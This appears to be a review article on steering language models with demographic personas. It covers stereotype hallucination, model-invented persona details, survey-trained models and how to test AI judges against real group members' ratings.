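When a group has real and well-known opinions, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned them from members or picked up a cliché. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) avoids this problem by using inkblots and abstract art, which have no established meaning for any group.

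Three hundred people looked at four images each and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. Other participants read a false statement that research had found differences between two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, and then predicted what each group would name. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. For the naming task, they received a persona such as "You are a Republican".

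The researchers then gave each set of words to a language model and asked which of the two groups it came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results when GPT-4o mini did the sorting.

| Groups | People, own answers | People, predicting | GPT-4o mini, with persona | GPT-4o mini, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans / Democrats | 49% | 65% | 51% | 90% |
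| Men / women | 54% | 75% | 51% | 85% |
| Extroverts / introverts | 60% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| City / country people | 51% | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Morning / night people | 52% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

Someone's group revealed almost nothing about what they saw in the images. People still expected moderate differences between groups, and GPT-4o mini predicted extreme ones. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". Unlike overweighting, it could explain differences that exist only in a model's predictions.

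For persona steering, the fourth column matters more than the fifth. When GPT-4o mini answered with a persona instead of predicting a group's answers, its Republican and Democratic personas gave almost the same answers, as did its male and female personas. Only the personality personas produced a large difference. Llama's persona answers were easier to sort by group, at 60 to 81 percent, but still harder to sort than its predictions. A model can therefore have a strong stereotype of a group and make little use of it when told to answer as a member.

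One weakness of the sorting is that the model received no examples of either group's answers, so it could recognise only differences that matched its own idea of the groups. If men and women saw different things in the images, but not the things a stereotype would suggest, the model could not tell their answers apart. For the same reason, GPT-4o mini had an advantage in sorting its own predictions. When Llama did the sorting instead, accuracy for those predictions fell to between 71 and nearly 100 percent, still higher than for people's predictions in every pair.

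### Filling in a person from three facts

A model may also make things up simply because a task calls for more than it knows. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, usually an occupation and one or two hobbies. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four kinds:

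| Kind of claim | Average share |
|---|---|
| Restated a fact | 25.9% |
| Took one common-sense step beyond the facts | 32.5% |
| Relied on a stereotype about a demographic group or occupation | 10.5% |
| Had no basis in the facts | 31.1% |

The last two kinds, which the researchers count as unsupported, make up 41.6 percent of the claims. The share ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 percent for Qwen3 8B, so newer and larger models have the problem too. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and the two sets of labels matched about 90 percent of the time.

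Some of the tasks practically required the model to invent details. Nobody can describe an apartment from its owner's job and hobbies, so that task is probably weak evidence of how a model behaves when it is free to leave things out. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27 percent in the most concrete task to 59 percent in the most imaginative. Judging with a demographic profile is closer to the tasks that required invention, because an AI judge must return a rating whether or not the profile contains anything relevant.

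About three quarters of the unsupported claims were inventions with no obvious link to a stereotype. The remaining quarter may matter more for a judge meant to represent a group. If a model invents different details for each simulated person, the errors may partly cancel out across many people. But a stereotype biases every simulated member in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove the error.

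Models made more unsupported claims about users who fitted a common stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, than about users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting (44.8 percent compared with 37.0). All 12 models showed this difference. When some facts about a user fit a stereotype, models seem to assume the rest of it.

### How far the comparison with people goes

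That last result resembles Skorinko and Sinclair's finding that people stereotyped more after taking the perspective of someone who clearly fitted a stereotype. More basically, telling a person or a model to adopt a view gives neither any more information about it.

People and models can also underestimate how much they are guessing. Couples who imagined each other's views were about as confident as couples who had asked. When Sun, Zhang and Sheng had models check their own claims about users, Qwen3 8B marked 13 percent as unsupported, while the outside judge marked 49 percent.

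People imagining someone else's view can use only what they already know about that person, however the instructions are worded. A persona, by contrast, could in principle help a model draw on what many members of a group wrote, as the names of Black Americans seemed to do.

The students in Galinsky and Moskowitz's study seemed to project themselves onto the elderly, but a model has no self to project in the human sense. The closest equivalent is its unsteered default answer, and a model that barely responds to personas will give roughly that answer for every group. People's own views are often a reasonable guide to the views of people around them, but a model's default doesn't necessarily match anyone's views. The AI judges that rated emails, for example, started out far too harsh for every group.

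Instruction tuning has no close human equivalent either. In the matched pairs that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, profiles moved judges away from some groups only after tuning. A theory based on human memory or attention wouldn't predict that, and the cause may be what developers reward.

The human experiments therefore suggest a hypothesis about models: a persona will increase stereotyping when it makes a stereotype more prominent, and it won't improve accuracy unless it also adds real information about the group. Researchers could test the first part by giving a judge the same demographic profile with one added fact that fits the group's stereotype, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. They would then need ratings from real people who match each description, because a woman who fits the stereotype of a nurse may really judge some texts differently from one who doesn't.

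## Do better wording and richer personas help?

Better wording can make a persona's text less stereotyped, but it has brought models only slightly closer to what group members say. Adding detail to a persona can help or hurt, depending largely on where the detail comes from.

### Labels, names and interviews

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 earlier papers and found that their persona prompts differed mainly in how they assigned the role and how they signalled the group. Prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or as an interview in which the persona has already stated her gender and race. They signalled the group with a plain label, with survey categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or with only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

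The researchers tried all nine combinations on five open-weight models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, and the researchers counted marked words, which appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. For Black women, these included "resilience" and "ancestors". The models also answered 100 Pew questions as members of eight groups, and the researchers measured the earth mover's distance between these answers and each group's real answers.

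The table shows the estimated effect of replacing a direct instruction with an interview, or a label with a name. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Marked words: interview | Marked words: name | Opinion distance: interview | Opinion distance: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −11.6 | −14.2 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.1 | −6.2 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −3.7 | −5.6 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
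| OLMo 2 7B | −3.5 | −4.5 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −15.3 | −18.9 | −0.006 | +0.001 |

Both changes reduced marked words in every model. They also largely stopped some models from switching languages. When OLMo 2 32B was asked to think of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions were not in English, although the prompts were. When the prompts used surnames instead of labels, all of its self-descriptions were in English.

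Fewer marked words don't necessarily make a portrait more accurate. Lutz and colleagues had no real self-descriptions to compare with and assumed that people's self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone. A surname may also reduce stereotyping because the model doesn't recognize the group it signals. Lutz and colleagues chose "Jeanbaptiste" to signal a Black American, but one of the resulting self-descriptions was of a history enthusiast from Paris. On the survey, where the groups do differ, names improved the match for one model, worsened it for another and made no reliable difference for three.

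Part of Gemma's improvement may also be an artefact. For some groups, it responded to every interview prompt by refusing or answering as an AI. The researchers removed these texts, and fewer words can reach statistical significance in a smaller sample. The larger Llama and both OLMo models rarely responded this way, so the removals can't explain their results.

Interviews reliably improved the survey match in four models, but the largest improvement was 0.019, where random answers would be about 0.25 away from the real ones. With most prompts, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did no better than random answers. Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88 percent of cases. It was fairly good at picking a group's most common answer, so its main failure was flattening the differences within each group, and none of the nine prompt types fixed that.

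These results and Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that interview-style profiles made instruction-tuned judges less accurate for all 16 groups could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the profiles with no profile, while Lutz and colleagues compared persona prompts only with one another. An interview could be the best way to present a profile and still be worse than no profile. The formats also differed, since Occhipinti and colleagues put the persona's details in the model's own turns and Lutz and colleagues put the whole interview in the user's message.

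### Detail that a model invents

A short profile leaves out most of what makes someone an individual, so many developers have a language model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas and six open models. They compared four kinds of persona:

| Persona | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
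| Census only | Age, sex, race and state | Census data |
| Objective | Adds facts such as income and occupation | A model, choosing from fixed lists |
| Subjective | Also adds party, leisure interests and similar traits | A model, in its own words |
| Descriptive | Census facts expanded into a free-form portrait | A model, in its own words |

The personas then voted in simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. As the share of invented detail grew, the simulated voters moved left, until the Democrat won every state in 2024. The same drift appeared in the 2016 and 2020 simulations, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

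The drift also appeared outside politics. Personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show only that the detail changed the choices. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

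Li and colleagues suggest that the persona descriptions themselves are part of the problem. Longer descriptions were more positive, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. Personas can also skew results more directly. If half of a state's voters are Democrats but a model makes 80 percent of its personas Democrats, a second model could vote exactly as each persona would and still produce a Democratic landslide.

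In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show how arbitrary such invented details can be. They gave five older models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a population of young people, 79 percent of them women. From the same answers, GPT-3.5 described 91 percent of the people as women, Llama 3.1 70B described 22 percent as women, and Llama 3.2 3B described none as women. GPT-4o described 99 percent of the people as White.

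The researchers then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30 to 94 percent in GPT-4o's descriptions and from 3 to 99 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking this trait to being LGBTQ+. Llama 3.1 70B showed a different association, with the share of atheists rising from 2 to 80 percent.

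A common quality check, having personas retake the same test, would have missed much of this. The personas based on the original questionnaires got personality scores close to the originals, even though the models had invented the person's gender, race and religion.

### Why invented detail adds no information

Let G be the group named in the prompt, D the detail that a model invents from that name and A the answer of a real group member. The model knows nothing about this member beyond the group, so D can't help predict A once you know G:

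P(A | G, D) = P(A | G)

For example, a model told to be a Black woman with a college degree might generate the detail that she chairs a tenants' association. This invented detail is no evidence of what a real woman with that profile thinks of rent control, though it would be useful evidence if she really did chair one.

Invented detail can still change how well a model uses the information it already has. Suppose 70 percent of a group agree with a statement, and a model given only the group's name always answers "agree". Its answer is correct for 70 percent of members but shows none of the group's disagreement. If varied life stories lead the model to answer "agree" 70 percent of the time, its answers will match the group's distribution. But its accuracy for individual members will fall to 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because the stories are unrelated to which members disagree.

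Invented stories could therefore reduce within-group flattening if they vary in roughly the way real lives do.

### Life stories written before the group is known

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) tried to get that variety by generating the story first and assigning the group afterwards. For their method, Anthology, they gave base models open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories. They used base models because instruction-tuned ones gave short, evasive answers.

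They then asked the model demographic questions about each story's narrator, repeating each question to estimate the probability of each answer. To match stories with real survey respondents, they multiplied the probabilities that the narrator had each of the respondent's traits. If a narrator has a 0.8 probability of being a woman and 0.5 of being aged 50 to 64, the story's score for a woman of that age is 0.4. They matched each respondent with the highest-scoring story and added the respondent's real demographics to it.

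The table shows the average distance from real answers in three Pew surveys. "Best profile" is the better of two ordinary demographic prompts.

| | Biomedical and food issues | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, best profile | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, matched story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, best profile | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, matched story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
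| Random halves of the real respondents | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The stories reduced Llama's distance from people by 3 to 10 percent, but it was still more than three times as far from people as people were from each other. The stories improved Mixtral's results on one survey and worsened them on two. The 18 percent improvement that Moon and colleagues highlight appears to come from comparing carefully matched stories with randomly matched ones, not with ordinary profiles. On the first survey, Llama's distance with randomly matched stories was 0.270, which was worse than with either profile.

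Moon and colleagues also tried writing each story from the respondent's demographics, instead of writing the stories first and matching them to respondents. This did worse on all three surveys with Llama, as you would expect if starting from a label invites stereotypes, but better on all three with Mixtral. The case for writing the story first is therefore weak.

Researchers still use model-written life stories. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) builds them from a series of interview questions and uses another model to filter out poor stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) also relies on long backstories. It aims to match the answers of groups and does not claim that a backstory can fully simulate a real individual.

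### Personas that defy expectations

A fact that contradicts a stereotype should be especially useful to a model, because the model couldn't have guessed it from the person's group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether models use such facts. They called a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending.

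In a Pew survey, 44.5 percent of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Seven models, all now outdated, wrote statements for personas that combined a group with an opinion. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The table shows how often the statements supported the opinion in the prompt.

| Subject | Opinion only | With a group that usually holds it | With a group that rarely holds it |
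|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The prompt stated the opinion, so the models didn't have to infer it. Adding a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, but adding one that rarely holds it lowered the score by 6 to 16 points. GPT-3.5 supported the stated political opinion essentially every time when the group usually holds it, and 83.5 percent of the time when the group rarely does.

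When the models did follow an incongruous persona, the result was less of a caricature. Among statements that took the persona's side, the average exaggeration score was 0.114 for incongruous personas and 0.146 for the others. However, the statements for incongruous personas were also slightly less varied.

It isn't clear how far newer models have overcome this. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models backstories based on real Pew respondents. With prompting alone, the models chose the respondent's answer 27 to 29 percent of the time, which Chu and colleagues blame on a tendency to fall back on generic answers. They raised accuracy to between 38 and 41 percent by training on other respondents' answers, not by rewording the prompt. But these figures combine respondents who fit expectations with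 those who don't. In free text, the two kinds of persona scored almost the same, though the scores measured word overlap and variety, not which side the text took.

Other recent results suggest that the problem persists. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models sometimes refuse to adopt a persona they consider contradictory. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1's partisan personas became more hostile to the other party after reading balanced arguments, while real people became less hostile. The personas drifted toward a partisan cliché, although they weren't incongruous. A direct answer would require repeating Liu and colleagues' test on the strongest current models.

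### Real details that don't settle the question

A true detail helps only if it is relevant to the question and the model draws the right conclusion from it. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that models could take true facts from a politician's life, guess how they related to the vote, and argue plausibly for a position the politician had not taken.

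Personas based on real accounts can also be stereotyped. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied a system that draws on published accounts of the lives of people with Down syndrome. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals and concluded that stereotypes could still enter through the model's training data, the tone of its replies and the interface design. One risk they describe is the flattering stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful and affectionate. A persona could repeat this stereotype even if all its biographical facts were correct.

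## Does data from real group members make steering faithful?

Giving a model real answers from group members usually brings its answers closer to the group's than giving it the group's name does. The size of the improvement depends on how well those answers match what the model has to predict. When couples asked each other about half the statements on a list, they got better at predicting each other's answers only for that half. A language model given answers to thousands of questions can also get better at predicting answers to other questions, but a few answers, or answers from the wrong people, often add little.

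A score also means little unless you know what data the researchers held out of training. A model may predict a familiar group's answer to a new question but fail to predict a new person's answers.

### The group's answers to similar questions

The smallest addition to a persona is a few of the group's own answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, five models, all now outdated, predicted how groups such as Democrats or women had answered a survey question. One prompt gave only the group's name. Another also showed what share of the group chose each answer to the five most similar questions, so the model was predicting a new question for a group it had already seen data on. These examples reliably improved the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5, and they also helped people who did the same task.

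The researchers also had 346 people read summaries of well-reviewed books and say how likely they were to read each one. Models given only the name "Democrat" put 25 percent on "very likely" and 13 percent on "very unlikely", while real Democrats chose those answers 12 and 33 percent of the time. The models apparently overestimated Democrats' interest in reading. The examples greatly reduced the error.

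Five real sets of answers also show a model that most people don't want to read most books, and some of this improvement may come from that rather than from information about Democrats. Giving the model another group's answers would separate the two effects.

Measured accuracy also depended on how the model reported its prediction. The researchers scored predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. A perfect match scores 0, and giving every answer an equal share scored 0.363. GPT-4 averaged 0.229 when it wrote down percentages, but 0.550, worse than equal shares, when the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Occhipinti and colleagues took their AI judges' ratings from letter probabilities, so those ratings may understate what the judges have learned about groups.

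Even with percentages, GPT-4 did not do much better than people guessing about the same groups (0.204 compared with 0.250, where lower is better, on the two datasets that people also tried).

Examples also help less reliably than these results suggest. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave four models five example questions with the group's answers. On Pew questions, all four did worse than with the best prompt that used only demographics. On the General Social Survey, the examples clearly helped one model, made almost no difference to another and hurt two. The researchers suspect that having to write predictions as structured data hurt the models' performance.

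### One person's earlier ratings

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used much more data, and trained the model on it instead of putting it in the prompt. The data for Llama 3 8B were 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. One version of the model saw only the text. Another also saw the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third saw the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater, from which it could learn how each person rated.

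When the researchers held out texts but not people, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number brought no further gain. When they held out people, neither helped noticeably. The number can't help with a person the model hasn't seen, but the demographic details should have helped if the model had learned how members of different groups rate texts.

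The model had mostly learned to recognise individual raters. Only one rater in the politeness data was an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, so that description was enough to identify her, while 24 were White women of the same age group and education. The demographic details helped most with raters whose combination was unique, and gave no consistent benefit for the most common combinations. Testing the model only on new texts would have suggested that it understood demographic groups.

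Learning about individuals did help the model predict disagreement. On texts that divided the raters, its predicted spread of ratings was closest to the real spread when it had the raters' identifying numbers. A model that has learned how particular people differ is less likely to predict the same rating for all of them.

### Values inferred from ratings

A model can predict a new person's ratings if the prompt contains some of that person's other ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using a shorter summary of the person's values. To write the summary, a language model read some of the person's ratings and described the values that might explain them, for example "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half of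 the people and tested it on the other half, all of whom had given at least two ratings.

They measured how much each kind of information reduced the logarithmic penalty that is also used to train reward models. Suppose a model with no information about a person gives that person's real answer a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. If earlier ratings raise the probability to 0.6, the penalty falls by 0.18, to 0.51. A summary that keeps 70 percent of that reduction lowers the penalty by 0.13 and raises the probability to about 0.57.

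On the four largest datasets, the summaries written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of the value of the ratings. Demographic details had little value on most datasets. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where the details included political affiliation and had more value than the summaries.

The summaries are guesses, since nobody asked the people what they valued and different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own descriptions, which would be closer to perspective getting, but they did not test this.

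They also sorted people into clusters according to which of 100 summaries best predicted their ratings. For the political survey, the clusters largely followed ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. For ratings of whether a chatbot conversation was toxic, two clusters kept 60 percent of the predictive value of people's earlier ratings. The two clusters differed in how readily people judged something toxic. But sorting people into four clusters produced groups with nearly the same demographic makeup.

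A demographic profile can therefore work when people's views differ by the traits it describes. This is often true of political opinions but mostly not of judgments of offensiveness.

### Training on thousands of survey questions

The largest gains for whole groups come from training on survey results. Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 Pew questions and how 22 American groups answered each one, which gave them about 70,000 sets of answers. They trained four models to predict each set from the question and the name of the group. They then tested the models on Pew surveys about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

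The table shows the average earth mover's distance from the groups' real answers. "Best prompt" is the best result without training, including prompts with examples.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
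| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training reduced the distance from the real answers by 32 to 42 percent. The abstract says up to 46 percent, which these figures don't support. The best trained model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a fresh sample of real people, which would score 0.031 for Pew and 0.033 for the General Social Survey. Before training, the smallest model was hardly better than giving every answer an equal share, which would score 0.178 and 0.208.

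The improvement carried over to new groups. The training data had no age groups, yet for people under 30, Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. For the four age groups together, training closed about 45 percent of the gap between the model and a fresh sample of people, similar to the result for groups in the training data. The gains were also fairly even across the 22 groups in training, which the researchers attribute to giving every group the same number of examples.

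A model's predictions can get closer to every group's answers just because it has learned how Americans in general answer surveys. To check for this, the researchers compared each group's real answers with predictions the model made for a different group. If the model uses the group's name, its predictions for college graduates should match graduates' answers better than its predictions for people who didn't finish high school do. After training they did, and the match got worse as the two education levels moved further apart, just as real groups' answers differ more. The untrained model showed no such pattern. This shows that the trained model responds to the name in roughly the right way, but not how much of the 32 to 42 percent comes from it.

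More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement. The researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance to about 0.07, still more than twice the distance between samples of people.

### Data about something else

Few developers have 70,000 sets of survey answers for the groups they care about, but they may have records of what people buy or watch. In October 2026, Lee, Perelli and colleagues tested whether such records can substitute for survey answers (*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*). They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, to turn each person's records into a written persona and guess the person's demographics. For each group, they then averaged the survey answers predicted using 30 personas that seemed to belong to it.

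These are the total variation distances from real answers to the General Social Survey:

| Information about the group | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.169 |
| One label, such as "You are Male" | 0.151 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 |
| Personas from shopping histories | 0.163 |
| Personas from a Pew survey about guns | 0.167 |
| The same, sorted into groups by real demographics | 0.154 |

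A one-line label beat every set of personas, even though each persona was based on a real person's behaviour. This was partly because the model often guessed demographics wrongly, so a woman's persona might be used to represent men. Sorting the personas by people's real demographics removed most of the disadvantage. On some other surveys, sorted personas did slightly better than the label.

The researchers then built personas from some of the General Social Survey's questions and held out the rest. This tested the personas on new questions, but only for the same people. When the personas used 80 percent of the questions, the average distance was 0.163 for personas based on answers alone, 0.149 for the label, and 0.134 for personas based on answers and real demographics. The combined personas had the lowest distance in all three random splits of the questions, and they helped small groups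 most. With 40 or 60 percent of the questions, their advantage was only about 0.002.

The label gave a single attribute, while the combined personas could include many, so the extra demographics may explain some of the gain. A profile with the same demographics but no answers would have been a fairer comparison.

*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, August 2026) took the idea further for one commercial audience, small merchants who accept card payments in person. The company Semilattice sorted public writing into 420 clusters of similar authors and trained a separate set of add-on weights for each cluster, which it calls a "mixture of minds". It held out the newest fifth of each cluster's records for testing, so the test did not cover new groups.

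The median cluster scored 0.775, where the score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's length. On a five-point scale, choosing the midpoint scores 0.75 when the real answer is one step away. The paper compares this result with other systems' scores on other datasets, but doesn't report how a demographic prompt would score on its own test. The "real" answers are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from the public text. Dahiya acknowledges that accuracy for the population as a whole hasn't yet been shown.

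### Better answers, worse patterns

Training a model on a group's own words can help it match the group's answers to single questions but still miss how those answers relate to each other. Williams and colleagues found that a small model trained on Reddit posts matched single answers better than persona prompts did but reproduced less of the pattern across questions. This difference in pattern grew when they combined the questions into 12 topics, where the correlation with the human pattern was 0.240 for persona prompts and −0.018 for the Reddit model.

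Persona prompts made answers less varied than the model's unsteered default, which already varied too little. Training on Reddit posts increased the variation, often beyond that of real people's answers in the survey.

A model's answers can become more accurate while the pattern they form across groups becomes less accurate, because small errors are enough to distort small differences between groups. Suppose two policies each have the support of 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of another. A model estimates support in the first group at 48 percent for one policy and 52 percent for the other, and in the second group at 52 and 48 percent. No estimate is off by more than 12 points, but the estimates imply that the group keener on one policy is less keen on the other, when the second group is in fact keener on both.

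A model that matched every group average exactly would reproduce this pattern, but it might not reproduce how individuals combine their views. Suh and colleagues train on each survey question separately, so their method doesn't directly teach a model which answers go together in one person. Simulating whole respondents would require data that keep each person's answers together.

### When a model beats human raters

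*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of language models. At least 50 women and 50 men had each said whether they found a series of online comments toxic, and the researchers added ratings from non-binary people. Without showing them the ratings, they then asked other people and several models to estimate what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic.

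A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct judgments.

That is a lower bar than it sounds. If a share p of a group finds a comment toxic and you ask k randomly chosen members, your estimate will typically be off by:

√(p(1 − p)/k)

When p is 0.6, an estimate based on one person has a typical error of 49 percentage points, because the answer can only be yes or no. The error falls to 28 points with three people, 22 with five and 7 with fifty. A model as accurate as asking three to five people is useful to someone who would otherwise ask one or two, but it is a poor substitute for asking fifty.

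Asking the model again doesn't help much either. Amin and colleagues split the average squared error of k combined estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is how much single estimates vary, and γ is how correlated their errors are. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model gives nearly the same estimate every time, so V is small and most of the error is bias. Direct answers from a random sample of the group don't have this bias, so estimates based on them keep improving as k grows.

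The advantage holds in fairly specific conditions, when the target is a group's average on a yes-or-no question, human ratings are scarce, and training text covers the group well. The researchers still recommend using human raters for rare or narrowly defined groups. Letting a model reason before answering could also make its estimates worse, apparently because it applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

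This mostly doesn't conflict with the failures of demographic profiles. Tests of profiles usually measure whether naming a group improves on saying nothing about it, while Amin and colleagues tested whether a model beats a few people. A model can do that by being good at recognising toxic comments in general. When the researchers isolated sensitivity to what distinguishes one group from another, which is what a persona is supposed to add, people still did better than the models.

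Asking a model what share of women would object is also different from telling it to answer as a woman. The first is the natural way to get a percentage, but it isn't always safer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to predict what groups would see in inkblots, it stereotyped far more than when it answered with a persona. Unlike many toxic comments, though, an inkblot has no widely shared reading that the model can rely on.

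### Reward models trained on particular people

Developers could use data from group members to train a separate reward model for each group, or a shared one that receives information about the rater. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model similar to the shared version, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, but it predicted ratings of single texts rather than preferences between responses. If their result carries over to preferences, a shared reward model could learn the preferences of people who supplied many comparisons, but demographic details would do little to improve its predictions for anyone else.

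Sorensen and colleagues came closer to the real task with the PRISM data, using their model to predict which of two responses a new person had preferred. Inferred values were again more useful than demographics, but the data contained only about 8,000 choices by 1,400 people, fewer than six each, so the results were too noisy to settle much.

The two experiments suggest that a person's past choices are a better guide than a demographic profile. Neither compares a reward model trained on one group's preferences with a shared reward model that has the group's persona in its prompt, so they don't show which would represent the group better.

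Training a separate reward model for each group leaves less data for each model. If 10,000 comparisons are divided evenly among 20 groups, each model gets only 500. Each model also gives a response a single score, so one trained only on women's preferences would hide disagreement among women.

### Testing a persona on one group

Suppose a company wants an AI judge to rate the politeness of customer service replies as night-shift workers would. To test the judge, it asks 100 night-shift workers to rate some replies from A ("very rude", scored 0) to E ("very polite", scored 1), and keeps these ratings out of the prompt and any training data. If the judge will have to rate new replies, the replies in the test must also be new to it. If the company plans to use personas for groups it has no data on, it should test the judge on a group whose ratings were all kept out of the prompt and training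 data.

The judge rates every reply without a persona, with a persona that names the group, and with a placebo that gives only a height and a star sign, like the placebos Schäfer and colleagues used. Here are invented results for one reply, with similarity calculated from the earth mover's distance as before. The average rating from all customers is 0.55.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation | Similarity to group |
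|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift workers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | – |
| Judge, no persona | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.800 |
| Judge, placebo | 0 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.865 |
| Judge, night-shift persona | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.875 |

Similarity rises from 0.800 with no persona to 0.875 with the persona. The placebo reaches 0.865, so naming the group accounts for only 0.010 of the 0.075 gain.

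The group's real deviation is 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05, and the induced shift is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, four times as large. But the placebo also lowered the average by 0.16. Subtracting that leaves a shift of −0.04 due to the group itself, which is in the right direction and about the right size.

The persona's ratings vary only half as much as the workers' ratings. One worker in ten found the reply very rude, but the judge assigns that answer zero probability. The company could use this persona to estimate the workers' average, but not to find out whether a reply will badly offend some of them.

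With 100 raters, the group's average for one reply has a standard error of about 0.03 (0.27/√100), so a deviation of 0.05 could easily be chance. The company therefore needs to repeat the comparison over many replies. It should also publish a separate result for each group, because gains in some groups can cancel out losses in others.

If the spread is still too narrow, the company can add some of the workers' real ratings to the prompt and repeat the test on other replies. It should then replace those ratings with ones from day-shift workers. If the judge does just as well with those, it has learned how customers in general rate replies, and the night-shift label has no effect.
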